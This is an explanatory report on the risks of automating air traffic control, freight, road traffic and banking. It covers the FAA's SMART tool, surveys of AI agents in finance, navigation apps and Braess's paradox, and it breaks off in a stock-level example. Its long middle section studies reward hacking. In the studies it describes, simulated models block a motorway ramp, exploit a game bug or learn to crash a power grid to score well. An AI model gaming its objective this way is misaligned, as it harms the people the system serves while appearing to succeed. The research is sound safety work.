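# Risks of automating logistics, air traffic control, road traffic and banking with AI

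## What is being handed to algorithms, and how much

Air traffic control, freight, road traffic and banking are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose interruption quickly harms many people. Each must coordinate thousands of aircraft, lorries, cars or payments that compete for limited runways, loading bays, junctions or cash. People once did most of this work with timetables, telephones and paper. Over several decades, operators have delegated much of it to software, which advises on, makes or carries out decisions that people used to make. Most of that software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, but some of the newer software is artificial intelligence (AI), which works from patterns in data.

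Software that takes over a task may optimize for a goal that leaves out something its owners care about. A fault may spread from one system to the next, similar systems may err at the same moment, and staff may stop paying attention or lose the ability to step in. The amount of harm depends a good deal on the kind of software and on how much it can do without a person's approval.

### What each sector coordinates

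Air traffic control combines two jobs, separation and flow management. Separation means keeping aircraft apart from minute to minute. Between airports, over most of the United States, controllers usually keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Flow management is done hours ahead by traffic managers, who compare the number of flights heading for an airport or block of airspace with its capacity, and delay or reroute some of them. Their most restrictive tool is the ground stop, an order that keeps certain aircraft at their departure airport. According to NBAA, the US business aviation association, they use it mostly for severe weather, major equipment outages and the threat of gridlock. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the US system, handles more than 44,000 flights a day and directs them between airports from 22 regional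 centres, as reported in The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). A separation mistake can cause a collision within minutes, while a flow management mistake usually wastes time and fuel but can also overload a controller.

In logistics, the storage and movement of goods, planners decide how much stock each warehouse holds, which vehicle carries which load, and in what order it makes its stops. They must also position crews without exceeding legal limits on working hours. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a lorry that arrives late may leave its driver without enough legal hours for the next load.

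City engineers set how long each traffic signal stays green and time neighbouring signals so that cars released by one reach the next while it is green. Navigation apps suggest a route to each driver, using speeds measured from other people's phones. Driverless fleets add software that steers each car and separate software that matches cars to passengers.

Finance includes trading, where buyers and sellers agree on a price; payments, where a customer or bank gives an instruction to move money; and settlement, when the money or securities change hands. Large payments between banks usually settle across accounts at the central bank. Timing matters, as it does at an airport, because a bank that waits for incoming money before sending its own payments can hold up the banks waiting for it.

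### Kinds of system and degrees of delegation

The simplest systems follow fixed rules. A traffic signal on a timetable might give the main road 40 seconds of green in every 90 during the morning rush, however many cars turn up. Anyone with access to the timetable can see in advance what the signal will do.

An optimiser needs a person to write down an objective, usually a quantity to minimise, and a set of constraints. It then searches for a plan that minimises that quantity within the constraints. A parcel company might minimise total driving time while requiring that every parcel arrives within its promised window and no van exceeds its capacity. A single van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so the software uses mathematical shortcuts to find a good order without trying them all. The company can read the objective even when it did not expect the resulting plan.

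A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. To build one that detects card fraud, a bank's engineers collect past payments, label each one as genuine or fraudulent, and run a training program that adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then score new payments without anyone having written a rule about which combinations of shop, hour and amount are suspicious.

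An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human involvement. Many agents choose each step using a large language model, which is a learned model trained on text. An agent asked to book a holiday might search for flights, compare hotels, choose a combination and, if its owner allows it, pay. Products often combine these kinds of system. A driverless car, for example, may recognise a pedestrian with a learned model and keep to a speed limit that an engineer typed in.

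Any of these systems can be given more or less freedom to act. At the lowest level, the system advises and a person acts, as when flow management software proposes a new route for a flight. At the middle level, the system acts unless someone vetoes it. A retailer's restocking software, for example, may send tomorrow's order to the supplier at a fixed hour unless a planner has changed it. At the highest level, the system acts alone, as when a bank's software approves or declines a card payment in a fraction of a second without an employee seeing it first.

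More sophisticated systems do not necessarily have more freedom to act. A timed traffic signal is a simple machine, yet it changes the lights without human approval. Rule-based trading programs have sent orders to exchanges for decades without a person approving each one, while firms still limit most of their AI agents to giving advice. Counting who "uses AI" is therefore a poor way to measure how much people have delegated.

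### Air traffic: the FAA's SMART platform

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began limited use of an AI planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), in the airspace around Washington, D.C. The supplier, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The contract also pays for new software to replace what the FAA's national command centre uses, and SMART is an addition to that new software. The company already sells a similar product to Alaska Airlines and other carriers.

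SMART takes in about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It uses them to forecast where demand will exceed capacity and to recommend different routes or departure times. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, which produces text and images. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the software works out the best flight path for every flight in the country. If that is right, SMART combines a learned model with something like an optimiser.

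The FAA's AI-assisted traffic management system only gives advice. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington review its output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to local facilities, where managers accept or decline them. Airlines can then refuse a reroute, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. People therefore have several chances to stop a bad suggestion, although human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks when the advice is usually good.

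In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), its contract announcement, the FAA argued that its staff react to bottlenecks when they could be predicting them, and that the resulting delays spread across the country. Weather and airport capacity data sit in separate systems, so staff have to consult many screens and spreadsheets. The tool would put a forecast in one place, so they could adjust flights before departure. FedScoop reported that the purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Any safety gain would come indirectly, from a calmer workload for controllers.

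The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, told NPR that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on the workforce (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, WVIA, 2026). This is a gap in the FAA's case, because controllers have to work the traffic that a new plan sends them and are well placed to know where a route that looks efficient on a screen causes trouble in practice.

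Early results are favourable but small. By 10 November the FAA had counted 180 rerouted flights, which saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) later put the count above 200. Delta Air Lines told the newspaper that 29 of its flights in Atlanta had accepted SMART reroutes on 4 November, and that FAA facilities in the area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. At 44,000 flights a day, 180 reroutes in 50 days come to about one flight in 12,000, though the tool covered only part of the country for most of that time. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. The high acceptance rate shows that managers agreed with the advice, but not how closely they checked it.

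The FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to all 22 regional centres on 10 November. In a letter to the agency, 24 House Democrats pointed out that the November expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and asked what performance data justified it. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was still validating the tool with airlines, which had asked to try it on more routes. He added that it runs separately from the systems controllers use. That separation limits the damage a bad forecast could do, but does not show that the forecasts are good. When a congressman pressed Bedford for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand, he did not name any, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

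Three days after the national expansion, the FAA halted all departures in the country for more than four hours, and some people suspected SMART. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reported the agency's denial. In a preliminary analysis, described in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the agency blamed a badly installed and configured network router. If that is correct, the shutdown was a conventional telecommunications failure unrelated to AI.

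### Finance: many agents, little autonomy

For banking, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of 196 firms by the two main UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of respondents use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Generative AI makes up 56% of the systems they reported. The top ten respondents account for 43% of all the systems and 62% of those rated most important.

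Four in five firms said they were already deploying AI agents, and a further 14% planned to within a year. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action, and a person decides whether to take it and carries it out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments.

A worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found a lower figure for agents, with 52% of financial firms reporting active use. Reuters (2026) broke that down into 29% running pilots and 23% that had gone further. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, according to Fintech News Switzerland. The gap between 52% and 80% is not evidence of growth over a few months, because the two surveys asked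 different firms in different places. "Deploying" an agent can also mean anything from a trial in one department to a service used by every customer.

In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) observed that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. In shopping and payments, agents have so far mainly made recommendations, and people still complete the purchase. Breeden did not expect this to last. Technology companies, payment firms and merchants are working to automate that final step, and she doubted that a person could realistically stay involved in every action an agent takes.

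### Freight and roads: software that moves things

Freight companies and road operators have been more willing to let software act alone, perhaps because many of the individual decisions are small. UPS, the American parcel company, spent much of the 2010s introducing ORION, software that works out the order of its US drivers' stops. Drivers can still depart from that order, but warehouse robots have no driver who could do the same. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and was introducing a machine-learning model, DeepFleet, to direct the robots' movements across its warehouses. The company expected DeepFleet to cut their travel time by 10%.

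Cities let software time their traffic lights long before anyone marketed it as AI. SCOOT, an optimiser that British engineers developed in the 1970s, uses detectors in the road to adjust green times by a few seconds at a time and reduce queues, without human approval. Driverless taxis are the clearest example on the roads of a learned model with that much freedom. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Its remote staff can answer a car's request for guidance, but the software does the driving.

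### The case for automating

Operators most often cite delays as their reason for automating. Bedford told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He thought SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. His guess is plausible but untested, though planners do have more options when they see a problem two hours early than when the aircraft are already in the air.

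Staff shortages are another reason to automate. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, NPR reported, and many of those it has work compulsory overtime. The agency's workforce plan, announced in FAA (2026), combines faster hiring with more efficient use of controllers and new technology. A tool that only advises traffic managers can make the day more orderly, but it cannot replace a missing controller because it does not separate aircraft. Dave Riley, a retired controller, similarly told NPR that SMART was another tool in the toolbox and doubted that it would do much about staffing. To save a large amount of labour, an operator has to let the software act, which also brings larger risks.

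Another argument for automation is that it could reduce human error. In a 2015 summary of a crash survey, the US road safety regulator assigned the last failure in the chain of events to the driver in about 94% of cases. The regulator warned that the last failure is not the same as the cause, but advocates of driverless cars often quote the figure as the share of crashes that automation would prevent. Driverless cars can also make mistakes that a human would not. The figure does still show how much room there is for improvement. The argument for automation is simpler in some jobs, such as checking card payments, because no bank could hire enough people to examine every payment while the customer waits at the till.

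### What older software can teach about AI

Much of the accident record concerns programs with fixed rules. Part of it also applies directly to AI, because many failures come from how a program is set up and used rather than how it computes its answer. If a warehouse orders the wrong quantity, the supplier has the same problem whether the number came from a formula or a learned model. An optimiser given a bad objective will optimise for the wrong thing, and a model trained on one may do the same. A person who watches a reliable machine for months gets bored, whether it runs on fixed rules or a learned model.

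The record is a poorer guide to how often AI will fail, and to how easily engineers can find and repair the fault. Training searches for the internal numbers θ that minimise the model's average error over a set of examples, (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i), where f_θ is the model, x_i is one of N example inputs, y_i is the right answer for it and L measures the size of the mistake. A small average error on the examples puts no limit on the error for an input unlike any of them, such as a pattern of airport closures that never occurred in the training years. The model will still produce a forecast, which may look as reliable as a good one. Hand-written software also fails on cases its programmers did not foresee, but an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular instructions and change them.

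When a large learned model fails, there may be no faulty instruction to find. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers acting together, and researchers can so far explain only part of what those numbers do. Engineers can test the model on many cases and retrain it when it fails, but fixing one case may change its behaviour in others. Agents are even harder to test because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, and a tester cannot try every sequence.

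In October 2026 House Democrats asked for an audit of SMART, worried among other things that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to generative models inventing facts in fluent text. If SMART is a predictive model, as Davis reported, the more likely error is a plausible but wrong forecast, such as one that shows room in airspace where a storm is about to arrive. A traffic manager would have to catch that by checking the forecast against other evidence about the weather.

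## Objectives that leave out what matters

Even a perfect forecast leads to a bad plan if the software using it has the wrong goal. A city may want people to reach their destinations quickly and safely, without filling residential streets with traffic. No detector measures all of that, so engineers program the software to raise something they can measure, such as average speed. This stand-in is called a proxy objective. A task is misspecified when its stated objective or constraints omit or distort something its owners care about.

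Researchers mostly study the problem in simulation, where they can define both the proxy and the goal it stands for, then score the same behaviour against each.

### The motorway merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a motorway that cars join from a ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard formula for human driving, which makes a car go as fast as it can but slow down when it gets too close to the one in front. A learned model set how hard the rest accelerated or braked, based on the position and speed of each of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

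The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, a formula called the reward scores the results, and the training program makes high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers call the resulting way of acting a policy. The true goal was short journeys with little hard acceleration, but the reward measured the average speed of all the cars instead of their journey times.

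Small models learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed went up. The average journey time also went up, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

An invented example shows how stopping some cars can raise average speed. If ten cars merge and all drive at 20 metres per second, their average speed is 20. If two of them stop on the ramp and the other eight speed up to 30, the average is (8 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 24. The average has risen by a fifth, even though two cars never arrive. Over the next 600 metres, the eight moving cars save 10 seconds each. Average speed is a poor proxy here because speed cannot fall below zero. Stopping a car that was doing 20 lowers the ten-car average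 by only 2, but that car's journey time keeps growing while it stands still.

Reward hacking is the usual name for an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the training environment has a bug or a missing rule. The merge is mainly a flawed reward. Pan and colleagues also came across a bug when they rewarded a plane in the video game River Raid for surviving without shooting. Some of their models found a fault in the simulator that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe. The distinction matters because engineers fix a flawed reward by changing what they measure and a loophole by closing it. *AI Finds A Way* acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp. An engineer could repair the merge either by rewarding short journeys or by forbidding cars to stop on the ramp.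 Loopholes are a bigger worry with AI agents that have access to live systems, where a shortcut can be destructive.

### Nine proxies and three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed proxies, including average speed, across four simulated tasks. Besides traffic control, the tasks were setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, playing River Raid and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. For each proxy, they trained models of different sizes and checked whether the true score fell as the models grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

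| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True score fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of journey time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
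| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Wrong concept | Yes | No |

A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. A traffic authority might care about both journey times and the emissions from hard acceleration, but give emissions so little weight that the software ignores them. A proxy with the wrong concept uses a different measure for the same idea, as when engineers define congestion as low speed although long journeys are what bother people. A proxy with the wrong scope measures too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speed only on its motorways because sensors are expensive, its software can improve the figures by pushing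 congestion onto local streets.

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as models grew, so a flawed proxy is not always dangerous. In River Raid, larger models trained to survive without shooting flew better and still earned more points because they passed more checkpoints. Three of the four traffic proxies did cause harm. These results show that a reasonable-looking measure can fail, but the nine examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often real proxies fail.

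### More capable models, worse results

Pan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable values as the smallest, depending on the task. Larger models generally scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal. In four cases, the true score dropped sharply at a certain size and the models began to behave in a qualitatively different way. In the merge, for example, models below that size joined the motorway, while larger ones blocked the ramp. The researchers called these sudden changes phase transitions, the term physicists use for changes such as water freezing or boiling.

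A sudden change is hard to catch in testing because an operator who sees good results from a small model would expect a larger one to do even better. A supplier could therefore make a safe product harmful by upgrading the model without changing the objective.

Factors other than model size also mattered. When the researchers gave the traffic model finer control over acceleration, its proxy score barely changed but its true score fell. Longer training had a similar effect in River Raid. The proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as models grew, but training on it for long enough lowered the true score.

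These models were tiny by current standards. The one used as the safe reference for the speed proxy had a single layer of four artificial neurons. The results therefore can't be used to predict whether a modern system would misbehave, or at what size it would start. They are still evidence against the hope that a more capable model will work out what its owners meant. Training rewarded these models only for the proxy, so nothing in it favoured the unstated goal.

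The team also tested whether software could detect bad policies. Their detectors compared the actions of an unknown policy with those of a trusted one and flagged large differences. For the speed proxy, three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. These were simple first attempts, but a policy can evidently do serious harm without looking very different from a good one, at least by the measures the team used.

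### How a good proxy goes bad

Average speed is a sensible thing to measure on an ordinary motorway, where faster traffic usually does mean shorter journeys. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition of reward hacking on that observation. They begin with a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, such as human-like driving. At each moment of ordinary behaviour, the proxy gives one score, P, and the true goal gives another, G. The proxy counts as a correlated proxy if

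E_base[ ((P − P̄) / σ_P) × ((G − Ḡ) / σ_G) ] = r, with r greater than 0.

P̄ and Ḡ are the average scores under ordinary behaviour, σ_P and σ_G are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores vary, and E_base is the average over ordinary behaviour. The formula divides each score's distance above or below its average by its standard deviation, multiplies the two results, and averages the product over everything that ordinary drivers do. The result, r, is the correlation coefficient, which is positive if the two scores tend to rise and fall together and 1 if they do so perfectly.

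Only ordinary behaviour enters the average. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so those moments carry almost no weight, and the proxy can be as wrong as it likes about them without lowering r. Training then searches for whatever behaviour gets the highest proxy score, including behaviour that no human driver would try. If it finds some where a high P goes with a low G, the correlation breaks down. Reward hacking, on this definition, occurs when a policy trained on a correlated proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did:

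J(π, G) < J(π_base, G),

where π is the trained policy and J is its average score, with later moments counting for slightly less.

This definition fits how people choose measures in practice. It also improves on an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy, which only a rescaled copy of the true goal could satisfy. The comparison with ordinary behaviour gives a clear threshold, because an operator whose trained system does worse than human drivers would have been better off with the drivers.

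In the merge scenario, Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher speeds clearly correlated with shorter journeys under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite, with higher speeds correlating with longer journeys. The two findings are compatible because Pan's team used runs of models in training, which drove in ways that people do not. A strong correlation in past records is therefore a poor guide to what will happen once software starts to optimise the measure.

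### Penalising unusual behaviour

The remedy follows from the definition. If a proxy is reliable only for ordinary behaviour, training should discourage the policy from straying too far from it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained models to maximise

J(π, P) − λ √χ²,

which is the proxy score minus a penalty. The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The χ² (chi-squared) term compares how often the trained policy and the base policy get into each combination of situation and action. To calculate it, divide the new frequency by the old one for each combination, average the results over what the new policy does, and subtract 1.

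Suppose human drivers spend one moment in 1,000 stopped on the ramp. If a trained policy doubles that to two in 1,000, χ² is about 0.001 and its square root 0.03. If the policy is stopped there for 200 in 1,000, χ² is about 40 and its square root 6.3. The penalty is therefore large for blocking the ramp but almost zero for small departures from human driving.

The team proved that a policy improves on the base policy's true score if its gain on the proxy exceeds the right penalty, with both measured in the proxy's standard deviations. The right λ is σ_P √(1 − r²), so a proxy that tracks the goal closely needs a smaller penalty. The proof covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches, and it does not show that any such improvement exists.

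Scores in the merge task are negative because they mainly count journey time, and closer to zero is better. Human-like driving scored −2,280. A model trained on average speed without a penalty scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. With the best version of the penalty, the score was −1,150, better than human-like driving and close to the −930 of a model trained directly on the true goal.

The penalty discourages good new ideas along with bad ones. In the traffic task, training with the penalty achieved more than four fifths of the improvement over human-like driving that training on the true goal did. In the epidemic task, even the best penalty the team tried kept only about a fifth of the corresponding improvement. An operator who brings in AI to find better methods than people use may be disappointed by a system that has to stay close to what people already do.

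The method is also sensitive to the choice of λ. In the merge, a λ of 0.00004 gave the best result, but a quarter of that gave about −54,000, nearly as bad as no penalty at all. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, pointed out that the earlier team had picked its best setting by looking at the true score. An operator would not have that score in practice, since having it would make the proxy unnecessary. They also found that the earlier method's policies still sometimes entered situations that the base policy never reached, which they attributed to too little training of the network that estimates how unusual a situation is.

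Liu and colleagues instead suppose that the true goal could be anything with a given correlation to the proxy. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of these goals. In the merge and the other tasks, the resulting policies had better worst-case scores than the earlier method's and did about as well on the actual goal. The better worst-case scores are partly built in, since the policies were trained for the worst case. Liu and colleagues must also assume a value for the correlation, and they admit that there is no principled way to choose the best one.

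### Can constraints fix it?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that adding constraints only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the right constraints and weights. In the merge problem, a rule could forbid cars from standing on the ramp for more than 30 seconds, but they could then creep along it at walking pace and still keep the motorway clear. A minimum speed would stop that but might force a car into a gap that is too small. Engineers can only write rules against failures they have imagined, and the original merge failure came as a surprise.

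The objection is fair but a little too sweeping. Some requirements are easier to state as limits than as part of a score, and regulators have already worked out many of them. A rule that aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart is useful even though it doesn't describe everything controllers want. The penalty on unusual behaviour still requires someone to decide which behaviour counts as ordinary and how heavily to penalise departures from it. Constraints work best for known dangers, but help less with a vague goal such as good traffic flow, or with a schedule that minimises cost.

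Another approach is to keep the flawed reward and correct it as problems appear. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a model on the proxy reward, pair its runs with runs of a reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better. A second model learns a correction to add to the proxy so that the scores agree with those answers, and the cycle repeats. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse run's score and leaving the better run's score unchanged. This suits cases like the merge, where the proxy scores most driving correctly but is badly wrong about one trick.

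The repaired reward produced better traffic than the human-like reference policy, but traffic was the only task in which the method never beat all its rivals by a statistically significant margin. The answers came from a program that knew the true goal and added some random error, not from people. People would probably spot a blocked ramp at once, but they might find it much harder to compare two versions of rush hour across a whole city.

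### Airspace and power grids

Researchers who train models to control air traffic face the same difficulty, so far in simulation. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, reviewed earlier attempts from the viewpoint of NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, where one of them works. They found that many of these studies leave out the number of instructions the software gives. Where a human controller says "turn left 30 degrees" once, a model that can only adjust headings in small steps may give three separate instructions to turn 10 degrees, then keep adjusting the path. Every instruction takes up a pilot's attention and time on a shared radio frequency. A model that keeps aircraft apart by giving constant instructions could therefore score well in the simulator but be unusable in a busy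 sector.

A more serious omission appears in one otherwise realistic study, which penalised its model only when aircraft came too close together. Real controllers must work in a fail-safe way, so that aircraft stay apart even if nobody gives another instruction. Under the study's reward, a model that points two aircraft at each other and turns one away at the last moment gets the same safety score as one that separated them ten minutes earlier. If the radio fails before the last-moment turn, only the aircraft that were separated early are safe. Carvell and colleagues wrote that such a reward allows decisions that people would judge extremely unsafe in real operations.

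They addressed the first problem by penalizing frequent instructions. The penalty led the model to act in short bursts, and a separate program combined each burst into one normal instruction. This greatly reduced the number of instructions in tests with no more than two aircraft at a time. The omission is also relevant to planning tools. The FAA has reported the savings from its SMART tool in minutes and gallons of fuel per flight, and neither figure includes the work of handling a reroute.

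Some researchers train models to reroute electricity by switching connections in a simulated power grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of this work, describes rewards based on how much spare capacity remains on each power line. Spare capacity is a reasonable proxy for preventing blackouts, but on its own it leaves out the cost of switching and the energy that the lines waste. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes a risk of using mostly negative rewards. A grid collapse ends the simulation and therefore the penalties, so the model could learn to cause a blackout. For example, if each hour of normal running loses one point and a collapse loses 20, then keeping the grid going for 100 hours scores −100, while crashing it immediately scores −20. To avoid this, the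 researchers designed a reward that is positive in most situations and never strongly negative.

### Braess's paradox

An objective can leave out something important even when no software is involved. Each driver wants a short journey and has no reason to consider the delay their trip causes others. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that, as a result, opening a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

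Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination, through either town A or town B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the destination are narrow, and each takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The roads from the start to B and from A to the destination are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, because if one were faster, some would switch to it. Each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

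Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from the start to A, across the link and on to the destination uses both narrow sections and needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow sections fill up. Once all 4,000 drivers take this route, each journey takes 4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better alone, because replacing a 40-minute narrow section with a 45-minute wide one would make the journey 85 minutes. They would all save 15 minutes if they agreed to ignore the link.

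The missing item is the delay each driver causes others. With 4,000 drivers on a narrow section, each one adds a hundredth of a minute to the journeys of all the others, or about 40 minutes in total. A driver who uses both narrow sections therefore spends 80 minutes travelling and delays other people by a combined 80 minutes. Switching to a route with one narrow and one wide section would raise the driver's own time to 85 minutes but halve the delay to others. An app that looks for its user's fastest route would recommend against the switch.

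If delays rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here, a new road can increase total travel time by at most a third. Real delays climb much more steeply as a road nears its capacity, so that limit does not apply. Some real examples fit the paradox. Traffic around Seoul's Cheonggye Expressway sped up after the city removed it, and congestion eased when New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990. Neither was a controlled test, and people may also have cancelled trips or travelled another way.

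### Navigation apps

Navigation apps tell many more drivers about the fastest route, which could either spread traffic out or send everyone to the same shortcut. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from simulations. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's simulation of its own service in Salt Lake City, in which average travel time fell by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Google has an interest in this result, but it is plausible, because a driver who avoids a traffic jam also makes the jam shorter.

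Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used vehicles' GPS records to estimate where people travel, and took real route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. They raised the share of drivers who followed the recommendations from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate imperfect knowledge.

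In heavy traffic, the apps reduced emissions when few drivers used them. As more drivers used them, the recommended routes converged on fewer roads, and in many cases the benefit shrank or disappeared. The worst results were in Rome, where full adoption of Bing Maps raised emissions 9.1% above the level with no app, and full adoption of Google Maps raised them 2.2%. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19 to 22% when everyone used them. The researchers suggest the results differed because the apps sent drivers onto major roads with spare capacity in Milan, but onto already busy roads in Rome.

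A TomTom setting designed to save fuel followed the same pattern as the others. It chose an economical route for each car but, like them, did not account for the combined effect of its recommendations. A simple route finder on an artificial grid of streets also followed the pattern, which suggests that the effect does not depend on sophisticated AI. Emissions rise with congestion but measure delay only indirectly. The study also used typical traffic conditions, so it does not show what happens when apps redirect drivers from minute to minute. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models that case mathematically and finds that live recommendations can increase total travel time and leave traffic stuck at the entrance to the network.

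Residents of side streets complain that navigation apps send traffic off the main roads. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) notes that an app looking for the fastest route may send drivers from a highway onto local streets to save a few minutes. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) modelled this for Interstate 210 in California. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the slow freeway even though the larger city streets beside it were faster. As app use grew, traffic moved onto those streets until, at about 17% use, both routes took equally long. This helps drivers who were stuck on the freeway but exposes people living along the other route to more noise and danger, which travel time does not measure.

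The Italian and Californian results differ partly because drivers without an app took different kinds of routes. In Italy they were already scattered across the city, so the apps gathered drivers onto main roads, while in California they stayed on the freeway, so the apps spread drivers out. A city would need to measure traffic on its small streets as well as its large ones to know which effect the apps have there.

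Trials on real roads could settle more of this, but Cornacchia and colleagues explain that they are difficult because a navigation company sees only its own users, traffic varies from morning to morning, and a large trial would need drivers' consent. Navigation companies also have little chance of routing traffic for everyone's benefit, because they cannot make a driver take a slower road. The operator of a driverless fleet could do this, since its software chooses the route, but it would need a reason to give its own passengers longer rides to shorten other people's journeys.

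## Supply chains and schedules planned without slack

A planner who uses software to find the cheapest way to stock a warehouse or staff an airline has to specify what counts as a cost. Rent, wages and unsold goods appear in the accounts every month, but losses from a closed port or a once-in-a-decade storm rarely do, so planners can easily leave them out of the costs the software minimises. The software then treats spare stock, crews and time as waste and cuts them. Engineers call this spare capacity slack, and it absorbs disturbances, as when a shelf holds an extra day's supply and a late lorry does no harm.

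People cut slack long before they had optimisers, but they often leave a margin, out of caution or because finding the last saving isn't worth the effort. An optimiser keeps cutting until further cuts no longer improve its objective.

### A stock-level example

Suppose a depot supplies a hospital with boxes of a surgical item and restocks once a week. Storing each box costs $1 a week. The hospital needs 100 boxes in 90% of weeks, 120 in 9%, and 200 in the 1% of weeks with a major accident. If the depot runs out in an ordinary week, a courier can bring more for an extra $20 a box. After a major accident, no courier can bring enough in time, and each missing box costs $500 in cancelled operations.

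One more box is worth stocking if

c × P(D > S) > h,

where S is the number of boxes already in stock, P(D > S) is the probability that demand D exceeds S, c is the cost of being one box short, and h is the cost of keeping a box.

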